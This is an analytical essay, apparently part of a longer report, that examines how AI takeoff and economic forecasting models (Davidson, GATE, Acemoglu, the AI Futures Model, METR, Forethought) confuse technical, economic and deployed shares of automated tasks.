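Economists and AI forecasters build models that predict output, wages and investment from the share of tasks automated. Output changes only after firms switch tasks to AI, so these predictions should use the deployed share. Most of the models instead calculate a technical or economic share, because computing power and prices are easier to project than firms' behavior. They then treat every task in that share as already switched.

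### The Full Takeoff Model

*What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson, 2023) estimates how many years would pass between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could readily automate all of them. Davidson started at 20% because a single success, such as self-driving vehicles, could account for 5%, while AI that could automate 50% might already have transformed the economy.

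Davidson distinguishes performing a task from automating it. AI can readily perform a task if, as described earlier, firms would profit from switching to AI and could do so within a year. AI can readily automate the task if there is also enough computing power to replace everyone who does it. In an example from his longer *Takeoff speeds report*, if people write a billion emails a day, AI has to be able to write more than a billion equally good ones a day. This extra condition changes the results by less than a year, because computing power for running AI is rarely scarce in the model.

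"Readily" is a stricter economic test than "cheaper with AI." If a hospital could save money by moving its scheduling to AI but would need three years to do it, the task would be economically automatable but not readily automatable.

The test also assumes low running costs. Davidson calculates that ten chips, each rented for about $1 an hour, match the computation of a human brain, so running AI with the power of a brain would cost about $10 an hour, and less as prices fall. He therefore expects AI to be cheaper than labor in any task it can do. He concedes that AI may be expensive when it can first do a task, in which case the date when switching becomes profitable would be the more useful milestone. The model leaves out the cost of checking AI's work, which offset most of GPT-5's cost advantage in GDPval.

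The model links tasks to the effective compute in the largest training run:

effective compute = efficiency of algorithms × computations per dollar × dollars spent.

Davidson's best guess is that, with the algorithms of 2020, a training run of 10³² operations would produce AI that could perform 20% of cognitive tasks, and one of 10³⁶ operations would produce AI that could perform all of them. The second run is 10,000 times as large as the first, but he considers any ratio from 10 to 100 million plausible. GPT-3's training run was about 300 times as large as GPT-2's, and he guesses that two more jumps of that size might be enough to get from 20% of tasks to all of them, which implies a ratio of about 100,000. The relationship between brain size and intelligence suggests a ratio of about 100.

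The economic test affects this gap. If handing part of a job to AI takes a lot of reorganization, firms will not profit from AI until it can do nearly the whole job. AI would then reach 20% only shortly before 100%, and takeoff would be faster. Under a purely technical test, the same AI would reach 20% earlier, and takeoff would look slower.

The length of takeoff is roughly the gap divided by the speed at which effective compute grows.

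| Version of the estimate | Years from 20% to 100% |
|---|---|
| Rough calculation, no help from AI | 8 |
| Full model, no help from AI | 12 |
| Full model, with AI speeding up research and growth | 5 |
| Median of 10,000 simulations with varied inputs | 2.9 |

Takeoff lasts 0.8 years or less in a tenth of the simulations that reach full automation by 2100, and at least 12.5 years in another tenth. The median year in which AI could readily automate all cognitive tasks is 2043. If the training run needed is about 100,000 times smaller, the median takeoff falls to 1.7 years and the median year to 2033. *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, a mathematical summary, gives a median takeoff of 3.6 years and a median year of 2045 for another set of simulations.

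### An economic share that behaves like a deployed one

AI's help shortens takeoff by a factor of about 2.5. Davidson explains the size of this effect with a simple calculation. Let *x* be the share of the work that people still do. If people concentrate on that share and AI keeps up with the rest, research goes 1/*x* times as fast. Without AI's help, going from *x* = 0.8 to *x* = 0 takes 0.8 units of time. With its help, it takes

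∫ *x* d*x* from 0 to 0.8 = 0.8²/2 = 0.32,

which is 2.5 times shorter. The calculation speeds up research as soon as AI could do a task, and nobody spends any time putting the AI to work.

In Davidson's model, if AI automates a share *s* of tasks, output rises by a factor of at least 1/(1 − *s*), because people move to the remaining tasks. With Davidson's best guess about how much those tasks hold back the economy, the factor can be as large as 1/(1 − *s*)³. Automating 20% of tasks makes output 1.25 to 1.95 times as high, and automating 50% makes it 2 to 8 times as high. In the median simulation, five years before full automation, world output is doubling every 8.4 years, and one year before, it is doubling every 0.7 years. Davidson says these growth rates are almost certainly too high because the model has no lag between developing AI and deploying it.

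Investors in the model also respond at once. When AI could readily automate about 6% of tasks, they "wake up," and the fraction of the world's AI chips used for the largest training run begins to triple each year. Higher output then pays for even larger runs. A lag in adoption would therefore delay some progress in AI as well as its effects on the economy, which is partly why Davidson lengthens his own estimates. He calls the model's result a "capabilities takeoff" and warns that an "impact takeoff," measured by AI's effect on the economy, could be slower or faster.

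However, Davidson bases the starting point on deployment data. He cites estimates that AI earned $10 billion to $100 billion a year. Global wages total about $50 trillion a year, so 1% of tasks would be worth about $500 billion, and he infers that AI could readily automate less than 1%. He discards simulations in which AI could already automate more than 1% of the economy's tasks or 5% of research tasks, which cuts the median gap from 4 orders of magnitude to 3.3.

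But revenue measures only what customers have bought, so if firms were slow to adopt AI that would have been profitable, the readily automatable share could already have been above 1%. Revenue also understates the share if AI costs much less than the labor it replaces, as Davidson partly acknowledges. Accepting some of the discarded simulations would allow wider gaps. Wider gaps make takeoff slower but bring full automation sooner, because AI starts helping with research earlier.

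Deployment can also change the economic share, because automating one task often standardizes the work around it, which makes neighboring tasks easier to automate. Davidson accepts this objection, but in his model only the AI's abilities determine which tasks it can do.

Summaries of the model often leave out its economic test. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes the starting point as AIs that "can do" 20% of all human jobs. This wording replaces the economic test with a technical one, and tasks with whole jobs. AI could readily automate 20% of tasks by doing a fifth of the work in every job, and still be unable to do any whole job.

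### Biological anchors

Davidson took his estimates of the computing needed for full automation from Ajeya Cotra's biological anchors framework (2020). Cotra estimated how much computing it would take to train "transformative AI," meaning AI that would change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. She used biological comparisons, such as the computation a brain performs and the computation involved in its evolution. Then she projected when training on that scale would become affordable.

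The framework does not track the share of tasks automated, so it has no 20% mark and does not measure takeoff as the time between two shares. Its milestone is closest to a technical one, based on what AI can do. The forecast includes paying for training, but not the cost of using AI for a particular task or the time firms need to adopt it.

Cotra's framework gives a median date of 2053, ten years later than Davidson's, even though Davidson used essentially the same distribution of training requirements. According to Davidson's report for Open Philanthropy, his date is earlier because his model allows more spending on training, includes faster progress due to earlier AI, and lets developers make up for a smaller training run by using more computing power when the AI runs. Cotra's date is for transformative AI, while Davidson's is for AI able to do all cognitive tasks, which he assumes needs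 ten times as much training. The gap would therefore be larger if both models forecast the same milestone.

### GATE

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) links computing to tasks in a similar way but derives investment from economic incentives. An imaginary planner runs the world economy and decides each year how much output people consume and how much goes into computers, research and other capital. The planner also divides computing power between training new models and running existing ones.

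The share of tasks that AI can do, *f*, depends on effective compute, *C*. In this model *C* is the largest training run, adjusted upward because a model can do harder tasks if it uses more computing when it runs. Let *T* be the effective compute needed to do every task, Δ the gap in orders of magnitude, and *f*₀ the starting share. Between *T*/10^Δ and *T*, the rule is

*f* = *f*₀ + (1 − *f*₀) × [1 − log₁₀(*T*/*C*)/Δ].

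Below that range *f* stays at *f*₀, and above it *f* is 100%. For example, if *f*₀ is 5%, *T* is 10³⁶ and Δ is 4, AI can do 29% of tasks at 10³³ operations, 53% at 10³⁴ and 76% at 10³⁵. Each tenfold increase adds the same share of tasks, whereas in Davidson's model each one adds a larger share than the last.

A gap of the same size also means different things in the two models. Davidson's gap starts at 20%, while GATE's starts where the share begins to rise from its initial level. GATE also does not separate cognitive from physical work, so its 100% includes physical tasks such as laying bricks. A gap of "four orders of magnitude" therefore gives a different forecast in each model.

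The share *f* reflects what AI can technically do. The planner then decides how much computing to use for running AI in each task, and uses AI where the benefits exceed the costs. Harder tasks need exponentially more computing, and tasks slightly beyond the largest model's training need even more.

That is an economic test applied to the whole economy rather than to each firm. The planner can use one AI model everywhere without considering whether a bakery with five bakers can recover the cost of installing it. GATE has no firms, so it leaves out firm size, which determined most of the results in the computer vision studies.

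The starting share again comes from actual use. Epoch AI chooses *f*₀ so that spending on computing, as a fraction of world output, is the same in the model as it is today. If firms have been slow to adopt AI, the lag lowers today's spending and makes *f*₀ too low. The share therefore starts as an estimate close to deployment and then grows according to a technical rule.

GATE does include "adjustment costs," which sound like the costs of adopting AI but are costs of building capital quickly. For ordinary capital, adding an amount *i* to a stock of *K* costs

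*i* + *a* *i*²/(2*K*),

where *a* is one year by default. Increasing the stock by 10% in a year costs 10.5% of its value, and increasing it by 50% costs 62.5%. The costs for computers rise even more steeply, partly because a chip factory takes about 1.6 to 2.2 years to build.

These costs can delay automation, since fewer chips mean smaller training runs and fewer copies of the AI. But once the chips and the trained model exist, AI starts work within the same one-year step of the simulation. If chip factories suddenly became cheap and instant to build, nothing in GATE would stop the planner from using AI in every worthwhile task, but a real insurer would still need time to connect and test the AI.

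GATE lets users assume that people whose tasks AI takes over either move to other tasks at once or never work again. The second assumption slows growth because the remaining tasks get no extra workers, but it doesn't add a delay before firms switch to AI. Another option makes the planner unsure whether full automation is possible, which can delay investment but not the use of AI that already exists.

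Epoch AI lists many limitations of its model. The model ignores the supply of training data and covers only the two extreme assumptions about displaced workers. It also leaves out competition among AI companies, the possibility that they hold back new models, and regulations that protect occupations such as judges. The list does not mention the time that ordinary firms take to reorganize. Some omissions may make the forecasts too fast, but leaving out technological progress outside AI, including any that AI itself would produce, probably makes the growth estimates too low.

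### Korinek and Suh's scenarios

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, study what happens to wages as machines take over more work. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) here means AI that can do every task people can do. They rank tasks by complexity, which they suggest measuring by how much computing a machine needs to do them. Machines can do every task below a threshold, and the threshold rises at a steady exponential rate whatever firms do. The share of tasks below the threshold is a technical share, because it measures what machines can do.

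Korinek and Suh assume full automation in 20 years in one of their two main AGI scenarios and in 5 years in the other. They took these timelines from a range that Geoffrey Hinton gave in May 2023, so the model can't be used as evidence about when AGI will arrive.

Their tasks are also far smaller than those in O\*NET. Teaching economics is one O\*NET task, but they would split it into steps such as recalling a theory, preparing a slide and reading a student's expression. They argue that new jobs only recombine such steps, so they keep the list fixed. A given percentage of these steps may correspond to a very different percentage of O\*NET tasks.

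While labor is scarce compared with capital, firms in the model give every automatable task to machines immediately, so the technical, economic and deployed shares are equal. This ends when the technical share passes

(*K*/*L*)/(1 + *K*/*L*),

where *K* is the amount of capital and *L* the amount of labor, in units that do the same amount of work. If there is as much capital as labor, the limit is 50%. When machines can do 70% of tasks, they still do only half of the work, and people do the rest, including some that machines could do. Wages fall to what the same amount of capital earns, so employers have no reason to prefer machines.

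This resembles the case in Acemoglu and Restrepo's model where cost limits automation, although here the cause is a shortage of machines. If there is ten times as much capital as labor, the limit rises to 91%. The shortage shrinks as the economy builds more capital, and with plenty of capital there would be no gap between the shares.

Korinek and Suh also consider "nostalgic jobs," such as those of priests and judges, which society might keep for people even if machines could do them. The tasks in these jobs would be technically automatable, but firms would never use AI for them, however long they had to adopt it. In another scenario, AI automates many tasks quickly but leaves a long tail of tasks that are hard to automate, for instance because of legal or cultural barriers. The curve that normally describes machines' technical abilities then also reflects limits on what people allow them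 to do.

### Acemoglu's ten-year estimate

*The simple macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu 2025, first circulated in 2024) uses a simpler method and reaches a much smaller estimate of AI's effects. It applies a version of Hulten's theorem, which implies that the economy's productivity gain is about equal to the share of tasks that AI affects multiplied by the average cost saving in those tasks. Productivity here means output for a given amount of labor and capital.

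For the share of tasks, Acemoglu combines two studies covered earlier. He starts with an exposed share of about 20%, from the ratings by Eloundou and colleagues. He multiplies it by the 23% of vision work that Svanberg and colleagues found worth automating, which leaves 4.6% of the economy's tasks. With an average saving of about 14.4% of the cost of each task, the gain over ten years is

0.20 × 0.23 × 0.144 = 0.0066, or 0.66%.

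He expects smaller savings in tasks that are harder for AI to learn, which lowers the estimate to about 0.05% a year. MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?* reports that he expects AI to raise GDP by 1.1% to 1.6% over the decade. GDP would rise more than productivity because firms would also invest in more capital.

Multiplying the 20% by the 23% is the weak step. The MIT article describes the 23% as a share of computer vision tasks, while the 20% comes from ratings of language models, which do different work and cost much less to set up.

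The two studies also use different tests, one for whether AI saves time and the other for whether it can replace people at lower cost. For a worker who earns $30 an hour, a $25 monthly chatbot subscription pays for itself if it saves one hour a month, even if the worker keeps every task. The share of exposed tasks in which AI's help is worth its price is therefore probably much larger than 23%. The savings in the last factor come from experiments on people working with AI, so the calculation multiplies a measure of time saved by a measure of replacement, and then by the savings from assistance.

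Finally, the 23% is based on what AI systems cost when Svanberg and colleagues did their study, but Acemoglu applies it to a decade in which those costs will fall. The table shows how much the step matters if the other two numbers stay the same.

| Exposed tasks worth switching | Share of all tasks affected | Productivity gain over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 11% (Li and colleagues' figure for vision) | 2.2% | 0.3% |
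| 23% (Acemoglu) | 4.6% | 0.7% |
| 50% | 10% | 1.4% |
| 100% | 20% | 2.9% |

Replacing the 23% could more than quadruple the estimate, but even the largest gain in the table is less than 0.3% a year. So the modest result depends just as much on the exposed share and the saving per task, both taken from studies of early language models. If half of all tasks were exposed, half of those were worth switching, and each switched task saved 30%, the gain would be 7.5%.

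*AI Economics* (2026), a blog post, compares Acemoglu's inputs with those behind an estimate by Anthropic. It finds that both use nearly the same shares of tasks, and that the whole difference in the results comes from the assumed gain per task. *Contra Acemoglu on AI*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, objects to the method itself because it leaves out what the essay considers AI's most important effects. For example, a sum over existing tasks cannot show the value of new tasks or of faster scientific research.

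Acemoglu's 4.6% is meant as an economic share, but the productivity gain arrives only if firms have switched all of those tasks to AI. His estimate therefore assumes that within ten years firms switch every task that passes his cost test, and none that become worthwhile later. He chose the ten-year period himself rather than deriving it from a model of how quickly firms adopt AI.

Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) also multiplies a share of economic activity by cost savings, but it counts a job as exposed if generative AI could automate at least half of its activities. A job with 51% of its activities exposed therefore counts fully toward the share, while one with 49% doesn't count at all. The count uses ratings by Eloundou and colleagues, which measure time saved, so a job that passes the threshold is not necessarily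 half automatable.

### What the survey of AI researchers asked

Forecasters often cite surveys of AI researchers instead of a model. In the largest, done in 2023 and reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), researchers gave a 50% chance of "high-level machine intelligence" by 2047 and a 50% chance of "full automation of labor" by 2116. The 69 years between these dates are not an estimate of the adoption lag, because the survey defined both milestones by when machines could do the work better and more cheaply than people, not by when firms would switch to them.

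The questions don't support that reading. The first milestone is when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and the second is when machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply. Both questions are about when this will be feasible, not when firms will have adopted the machines. Both milestones are economic because machines have to be cheaper as well as better.

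The dates should therefore be close together. If machines can do every task in a job, only combining the tasks remains, and that is arguably a task too. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the report on the first survey, described the two questions as logically similar, but the answers were already far apart.

| Survey year | 50% chance for every task | 50% chance for every occupation | Gap in years |
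|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |

The gap shrank by 35 years between 2022 and 2023, and researchers are unlikely to have changed their minds that much in a year about how quickly firms adopt technology. The years they gave for a 10% chance, 2027 and 2037, are only ten years apart, which would also be odd if the gap measured how long adoption takes.

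The wording is a more likely cause. Someone who hears "every occupation" may picture whole jobs, with their responsibilities and relationships, while someone who hears "every task" may picture a list of separate skills. Other changes in wording also affected the answers. People who estimated the probability of a milestone by given years implied later dates than people who named the year for a given probability. Fewer people also answered the question about occupations (774) than the one about tasks (1,714).

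Neither date is a forecast of deployment, and both are now three years old. To learn how long researchers expect adoption to lag, a survey team would have to ask the same people when machines will be able to do a job more cheaply and when most employers will have switched to them.

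## Models of AI research and the meaning each uses

Some forecasters model only the companies that develop AI. If AI takes over much of these companies' research, AI improves faster and every later milestone arrives sooner. Like models of the whole economy, these models need the share of work that companies have actually switched to AI, but they mostly calculate what AI is able to do and assume that the company hands the work over immediately.

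### The milestones in the AI Futures Model

The most detailed example is the *AI Futures Model* (2025) from the AI Futures Project, the group that wrote the scenario *AI 2027*. It follows a leading AI company through three stages. First, AI automates the company's coding. Next, AI acquires *research taste*, which is skill at choosing research directions, picking experiments and learning from the results. In the third stage, AI does all the research, and the model estimates how quickly the AI can improve itself.

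The coding stage ends with the Automated Coder, the point at which the company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. More precisely, AI using 5% of the company's computing power could then do as much coding on its own as the engineers could do without AI. The next milestone, the Superhuman AI Researcher, must meet the same coding standard and, with 1% of the computing power, match the research taste of a staff in which everyone is as good as the company's best researcher.

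Both tests are partly economic because they limit how much computing power the AI can use. An AI that matched the engineers only by using half the company's chips would fail. But neither test requires the company to replace anyone. Each concerns a hypothetical choice between staff and AI, and the company can keep both.

Suppose AI does 95% of a coding project almost instantly but takes 20 times as long as the engineers on the last 5%. AI working alone would take as long as the engineers working alone (0.05 × 20 = 1), so it just passes the test. If the engineers do the last 5% and AI does the rest, the project takes a twentieth of the time. A company forced to give up either AI or its engineers would be indifferent, but firing the engineers would reduce its output by 95% compared with using both. Similarly, in the model's median case, engineers with AI are 32 times as productive as engineers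 without it when the Automated Coder arrives. A forecast that the Automated Coder will arrive in 2028 therefore doesn't imply that the engineers will be gone by then.

The milestone for the wider economy, Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), is also defined by what AI could do. TED-AI is at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Given the resources of a large technology company and three months to prepare, it could fully automate 95% of remote jobs in the United States. It must be able to do any 10% of those jobs at the same time, using half of the country's AI computing power. As in Davidson's "readily automate" test, the preparation time is hypothetical, so TED-AI could exist for years while people still held most remote jobs.

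The model has no such delay inside the AI company. The share of coding tasks that AI can do rises along an S-shaped curve as effective compute grows, and the company divides people and chips among the tasks in whatever way gets the most coding done. Since August 2026 the model has included one lag, because a better algorithm now helps only after the company has trained a new AI with it. This lag makes very fast takeoffs less likely, but it delays the building of AI rather than its adoption.

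### Three ways to date the Automated Coder

The model needs an estimate of how much effective compute the Automated Coder requires. At first the AI Futures Project based this estimate only on METR's time horizons. In August 2026 it added estimates based on coding uplift and on revenue.

Time horizons measure what AI can do on test tasks, so this estimate uses the technical meaning of automation. The forecaster extrapolates the trend to the horizon an Automated Coder would need, but that required horizon is largely a guess. In April 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo cut his guess from three years to one, at an 80% success rate. The forecast date also depends on whether each doubling of the horizon is easier than the last. Changing the parameter that controls this can move the date from 2028 to 2049.

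The uplift method starts from how much AI speeds up engineers now. An uplift of 1x means no help, so the method tracks uplift minus 1 and assumes that this quantity keeps doubling at a constant rate. If *U* is today's uplift, *A* the uplift at which the Automated Coder arrives and *d* the doubling time, the wait is

*d* × log₂[(*A* − 1)/(*U* − 1)].

Kokotajlo's median estimates are an uplift of 2x, a doubling time of five months and arrival at an uplift of 20x. Together they imply a wait of 5 × log₂(19), or about 21 months, from August 2026. The table changes one of these estimates at a time.

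| Assumption | Wait in months | Automated Coder arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's medians | 21 | May 2028 |
| Uplift is now 1.2x, the top of METR's trial result | 33 | May 2029 |
| Uplift is now 4x, as Anthropic's staff reported | 13 | September 2027 |
| Uplift minus 1 doubles every 3.5 months | 15 | November 2027 |
| The Automated Coder arrives at 32x | 25 | September 2028 |

METR's trial and Anthropic's survey differ widely, but using one instead of the other changes the date by only 20 months, which is an advantage of uplift over time horizons. Uplift also reflects deployment, because AI speeds up only the engineers who use it. A company whose engineers made poor use of excellent AI would have a low uplift.

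The revenue method uses the sales of the leading AI developer, which have grown tenfold for every 15-point rise in Epoch AI's index of benchmark scores. The forecasters guess the company's revenue when the Automated Coder arrives, then work out when the index will reach the corresponding level. Revenue also measures deployment, but mostly deployment by customers. If customers are still starting to use AI that was already worth buying a year ago, revenue grows faster than ability and the forecast date is too early. If they hold back for longer than the forecasters expect, the date is too late.

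All three methods gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the same people chose the thresholds and acknowledge that they may have leaned towards their existing views without noticing. All three estimates also use the same model, with the same projections of computing power and staff. An ability measure and two deployment measures should agree if adoption keeps up with ability, which is plausible inside an AI company but much less so among its customers.

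### How the forecasts moved

The table gives each forecaster's median date for the Automated Coder, after adjustments for what the model leaves out.

| Update | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Halstead |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | late 2029 | 2032 | none |
| April 2026 | mid-2028 | mid-2030 | none |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 | January 2029 |

In December the model gave Lifland a median of late 2030, and he added more than a year to allow for possible mistakes in the model and shortages of training data. The change in April came mainly from shorter estimates of how long time horizons take to double. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo lowered his estimate from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland lowered his from 5.5 to 4.5. The August forecasts are very uncertain. Lifland gave a 10% chance of an Automated Coder by June 2027 and a 10% chance that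 it would not arrive by October 2070.

The August update also clarified that the forecasts would from then on assume progress goes as fast as is technically feasible, for example with no government intervention to slow it down. Earlier documents had implied that the forecasts allowed for such slowdowns, but some of the forecasters had assumed there would be none, so the December and April rows are not strictly comparable with the August row. The clarification doesn't mention slow adoption by customers, which could still delay progress by reducing the revenue that pays for chips.

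In November, after METR's assessment of Anthropic implied a 1.7x speed-up from AI, the forecasters turned to predicting when the Superhuman AI Researcher would arrive. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of the model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. The forecasters now all expect the Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, if nobody deliberately slows progress much, and give a 35% to 65% chance of TED-AI before 2028. In August, Kokotajlo had given the Superhuman AI Researcher only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

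Lifland and colleagues reached the new dates in several ways, again with a mixture of meanings.

| What they extrapolated | Superhuman AI Researcher | Closest meaning |
|---|---|---|
| AI's research taste | July or September 2027 | Technical |
| Labor uplift reported by staff | mid-2028 | Deployed |
| Share of Anthropic's research at each level of automation | late 2027 | Deployed |
| Research uplift gained per point of the benchmark index | July or December 2027 | Both |
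| The AI Futures Model, keeping only simulations with a 1.7x speed-up in November | February 2027 | Both |

The automation levels come closest to measuring the handover itself, but the trend covers only a short period and AI models rated the work. The February date is the least certain. The dates moved later when Lifland and colleagues also required simulations to show a speed-up of only 1.2x in May.

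Other forecasters broadly accept the direction of the change. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates that a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He also distinguishes the time until a system with certain abilities exists, the time until AI affects the physical world, and the time until people are no longer involved in AI research. The AI Futures Project's dates are for the first of these. The third would come only when a company chose to allow it.

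### METR's simpler model

The AI Futures Model has 33 parameters. Kwa built a version with eight, in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (February 2026). It treats coding and research taste as one kind of work. Let *L* be the number of human researchers, *C* computing power, *S* the efficiency of algorithms and *f* the share of research tasks automated. Research output is

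*R* = [*L*/(1 − *f*)]^α × *C*^ζ,

where α and ζ determine how much output rises with extra labor and extra computing. Algorithms then improve at the rate

d*S*/d*t* = *R* × *S*^(1 − β).

A larger β means that improvements get harder to find as algorithms get better. Effective compute is *C* × *S*, and it determines the automated share:

*f* = 1/[1 + (*E*/(*C* × *S*))^*v*].

*E* is the effective compute at which AI can automate half of the tasks, and *v* sets how quickly the automated share, *f*, rises after that. For *f* to go from 50% to 73%, effective compute has to grow by a factor of e^(1/*v*), which is between 4.5 and 67 for Kwa's range of *v*. The equations form a feedback loop in which better algorithms raise *f*, researchers concentrate on the remaining tasks, and algorithms improve faster still.

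Kwa assumes that *f* was between 0.25 and 0.5 in January 2026. He also assumes that research staff doubles and computing power grows 2.6-fold every year until 2029, with slower growth afterwards. In the median simulation, AI automates 99% of AI research and development in 2032. In most simulations, research output is 300 to 3,000 times as high by 2035, even though *f* never reaches 100%.

### Why *f* has to be the deployed share

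As in Davidson's model, the term 1/(1 − *f*) comes from moving people to the tasks that AI does not do. Suppose a company has 100 researchers and every project needs ten equal tasks, with ten people on each. AI takes over five of the tasks and does them so fast that nobody waits for it. The company moves the 50 freed people to the other five tasks, so each has 20 people and projects finish twice as fast. In general, each remaining task gets 1/(1 − *f*) times as many researchers as before. Kwa's starting range of 0.25 to 0.5 for *f* therefore gives a speed-up of 1.33x to 2x.

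The speed-up depends on the company moving researchers from the tasks AI can do to the remaining ones. If AI could do five of the ten tasks but researchers kept doing all ten, the speed-up would be 1x. The full speed-up also requires that the automated tasks take none of the researchers' time. If checking AI's work takes a fraction *c* of the time the work used to take, the speed-up is only 1/(1 − *f* + *cf*). With *f* at 0.5 and *c* at 0.2, that is 1.67x instead of 2x.

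The formula needs the share of tasks actually switched to AI, net of the work of checking AI's output. METR describes *f* as both the fraction of "automatable" tasks and the fraction of "automated" tasks. The model calculates *f* from effective compute, which determines what AI can do, and then uses it as though AI were already doing that work.

The size of the error depends on α. The table uses 0.25, which is within Kwa's range.

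| *f* | Speed-up of labor | Gain in research output |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.33x | 7% |
| 0.5 | 2x | 19% |
| 0.9 | 10x | 78% |
| 0.99 | 100x | 216% |

If AI could do half of the tasks but researchers had handed over only a quarter, the model would predict a gain of 19% when the real gain was 7%. It would overstate total research output by about 11%, which is small compared with the other uncertainties. The same mistake is much more serious near full automation. If AI could do 99% of the tasks and researchers had handed over 90%, the model would overstate output by 78%. Companies are likely to be slowest to hand over the last few tasks, which probably include deciding what to work on and whether to trust the results.

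The methods Kwa suggests for measuring *f* don't all measure the same kind of share. A staff survey or randomized trial that found a 2x uplift would imply a deployed share of 0.5, while an estimate based on time horizons would give a technical share. Starting the model from a survey would correct today's value of *f*, but the S-shaped curve would still project future values from what AI can do.

The evidence from Anthropic is hard to fit into the formula. A 1.7x speed-up requires *f* to be about 0.88 if α is 0.25, or 0.78 if α is 0.35, the top of Kwa's range. The actual requirement is higher, because part of AI progress comes from larger training runs, which automated research doesn't speed up directly. The illustrative calculations from Anthropic's records gave a deployed share of only 22% to 40%. At 40%, the formula gives a speed-up of 1.2x, even with the larger α. Perhaps AI's contribution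 is smaller than METR guessed, or labor matters more than it does in the model. Some of AI's work may also be research that nobody would have done without AI.

Estimates of how much uplift would double the pace of progress also differ. A July note from METR (2026) gives Kwa's guess of about 3.5x for researchers. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* puts the figure at about 5x and calculates that the AI Futures Model implies about 8x. Anthropic's estimate was roughly ten times the uplift it observed, or about 40x. These figures mostly measure how much faster each person works, whereas *L*/(1 − *f*) counts the equivalent of extra people, who add less because they get in one another's way. The AI Futures Project treats a 16-fold increase in coding labor as roughly equal to making each coder four times as fast. With α at 0.25, Kwa's formula requires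 the same 16-fold increase to double research output, so it fits the lower estimates fairly well. To reach that increase, AI would have to be doing 94% of the research tasks.

### Forethought's model of a software intelligence explosion

A software intelligence explosion is a period in which AI improves itself faster and faster without extra computing power. Davidson and Tom Houlden model it for Forethought, a research organization, in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* They estimate its speed from past trends in how much less computing power AI needs to reach the same performance, and convert each gain into an equivalent number of extra researchers working in parallel.

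The model covers what happens after AI has fully automated AI research, so it assumes that the deployed share of research is 100% from the start of the explosion, with a gradual boost from AI before then. It also assumes that each improved AI starts work as soon as it is ready. The deployed share in the rest of the economy could still be close to zero.

The result depends mainly on *r*, the number of times software efficiency doubles when total research effort to date doubles. One more doubling of efficiency then requires 2^(1/*r*) times as much total effort. But the doubling also provides twice as many AI researchers, so each doubling takes

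2^(1/*r* − 1)

times as long as the one before. If *r* is above 1, the doublings get faster. With an *r* of 1.56, one of the values in the older *AI 2027* model, each takes 78% as long as the last. If the first took three months, the next nine would take less than ten months in total. With an *r* of 0.8, each would take 19% longer than the last and there would be no explosion.

The AI Futures Project prefers to model research taste directly because it expects taste to drive any explosion. In its December 2025 median case, improvements in taste alone aren't enough to cause one, because each doubling takes 20% longer than the last. The doublings get faster in 38% of its simulations. In the rest, growth in computing power can still produce a rapid takeoff. Forethought's model leaves out that growth by design.

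The assumption of immediate deployment becomes harder to defend as the doublings get shorter. A company that spends a month training each new AI and checking that it is safe to put in charge of research can't complete a generation in two weeks. Davidson has also made a simpler toy model, which Lifland and colleagues included among their November methods. In that model, superintelligence arrives in about a year if a software-only explosion is possible.

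### Objections and replies

Readers of the August update asked how a measure of how much AI speeds up engineers could show when a company would no longer need them. One pointed out that any uplift multiplied by zero engineers is still zero. Someone replied in the AI Futures Project discussion that AI is gradually taking over coding work and will eventually do all of it, so uplift shows how close AI is to that point. The reader answered that an engineer who plans a component and asks AI to write it is very different from a manager who asks AI for a working system.

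In Kwa's model, an uplift of 20x corresponds to an *f* of 0.95, and an uplift of 100x to 0.99. At any finite uplift, there may be some task that only people can do, and the Automated Coder has to do that task too. Uplift is still useful for estimating when little human work will remain, but it is much weaker evidence about when none will.

Other readers distrusted the revenue method because a company can sell more AI without getting much closer to replacing its engineers, and competition can hold revenue down while AI improves. The AI Futures Project concedes that the method ignores profit margins and the share of computing that goes to customers, and it gives uplift the most weight. A commenter on *Q1 2026 timelines update* (2026) suggests comparing what customers spend on AI for coding with the combined income of all software engineers. That ratio would be closer to a deployed share of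 coding, but cheap AI would make it too low, as with Davidson's revenue estimate.

Kwa objects to the AI Futures Model's complexity and its sensitivity to time horizons. He also considers it arbitrary that the model's curve for the share of coding tasks automated levels off at 105% instead of 100%. The AI Futures Project responds that a curve approaching exactly 100% would always leave some important coding tasks that people do better, which it considers unrealistic. The AI Futures Model therefore gives a date for full automation of coding, while Kwa's model gives a date only for 99% automation.

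The forecasts have also been wrong in both directions. The December 2025 model put full coding automation three to five years later than the *AI 2027* model had, mainly because the older model had overestimated how much AI would speed up research before that point. The older model also left out diminishing returns and contained a bug. Eleven months later, evidence from Anthropic suggested that the correction had gone too far. Mowshowitz thinks forecasters should have responded months earlier to what AI companies were already reporting. He also warns that when growth is exponential, small changes in how fast it accelerates can move the forecast date a lot.

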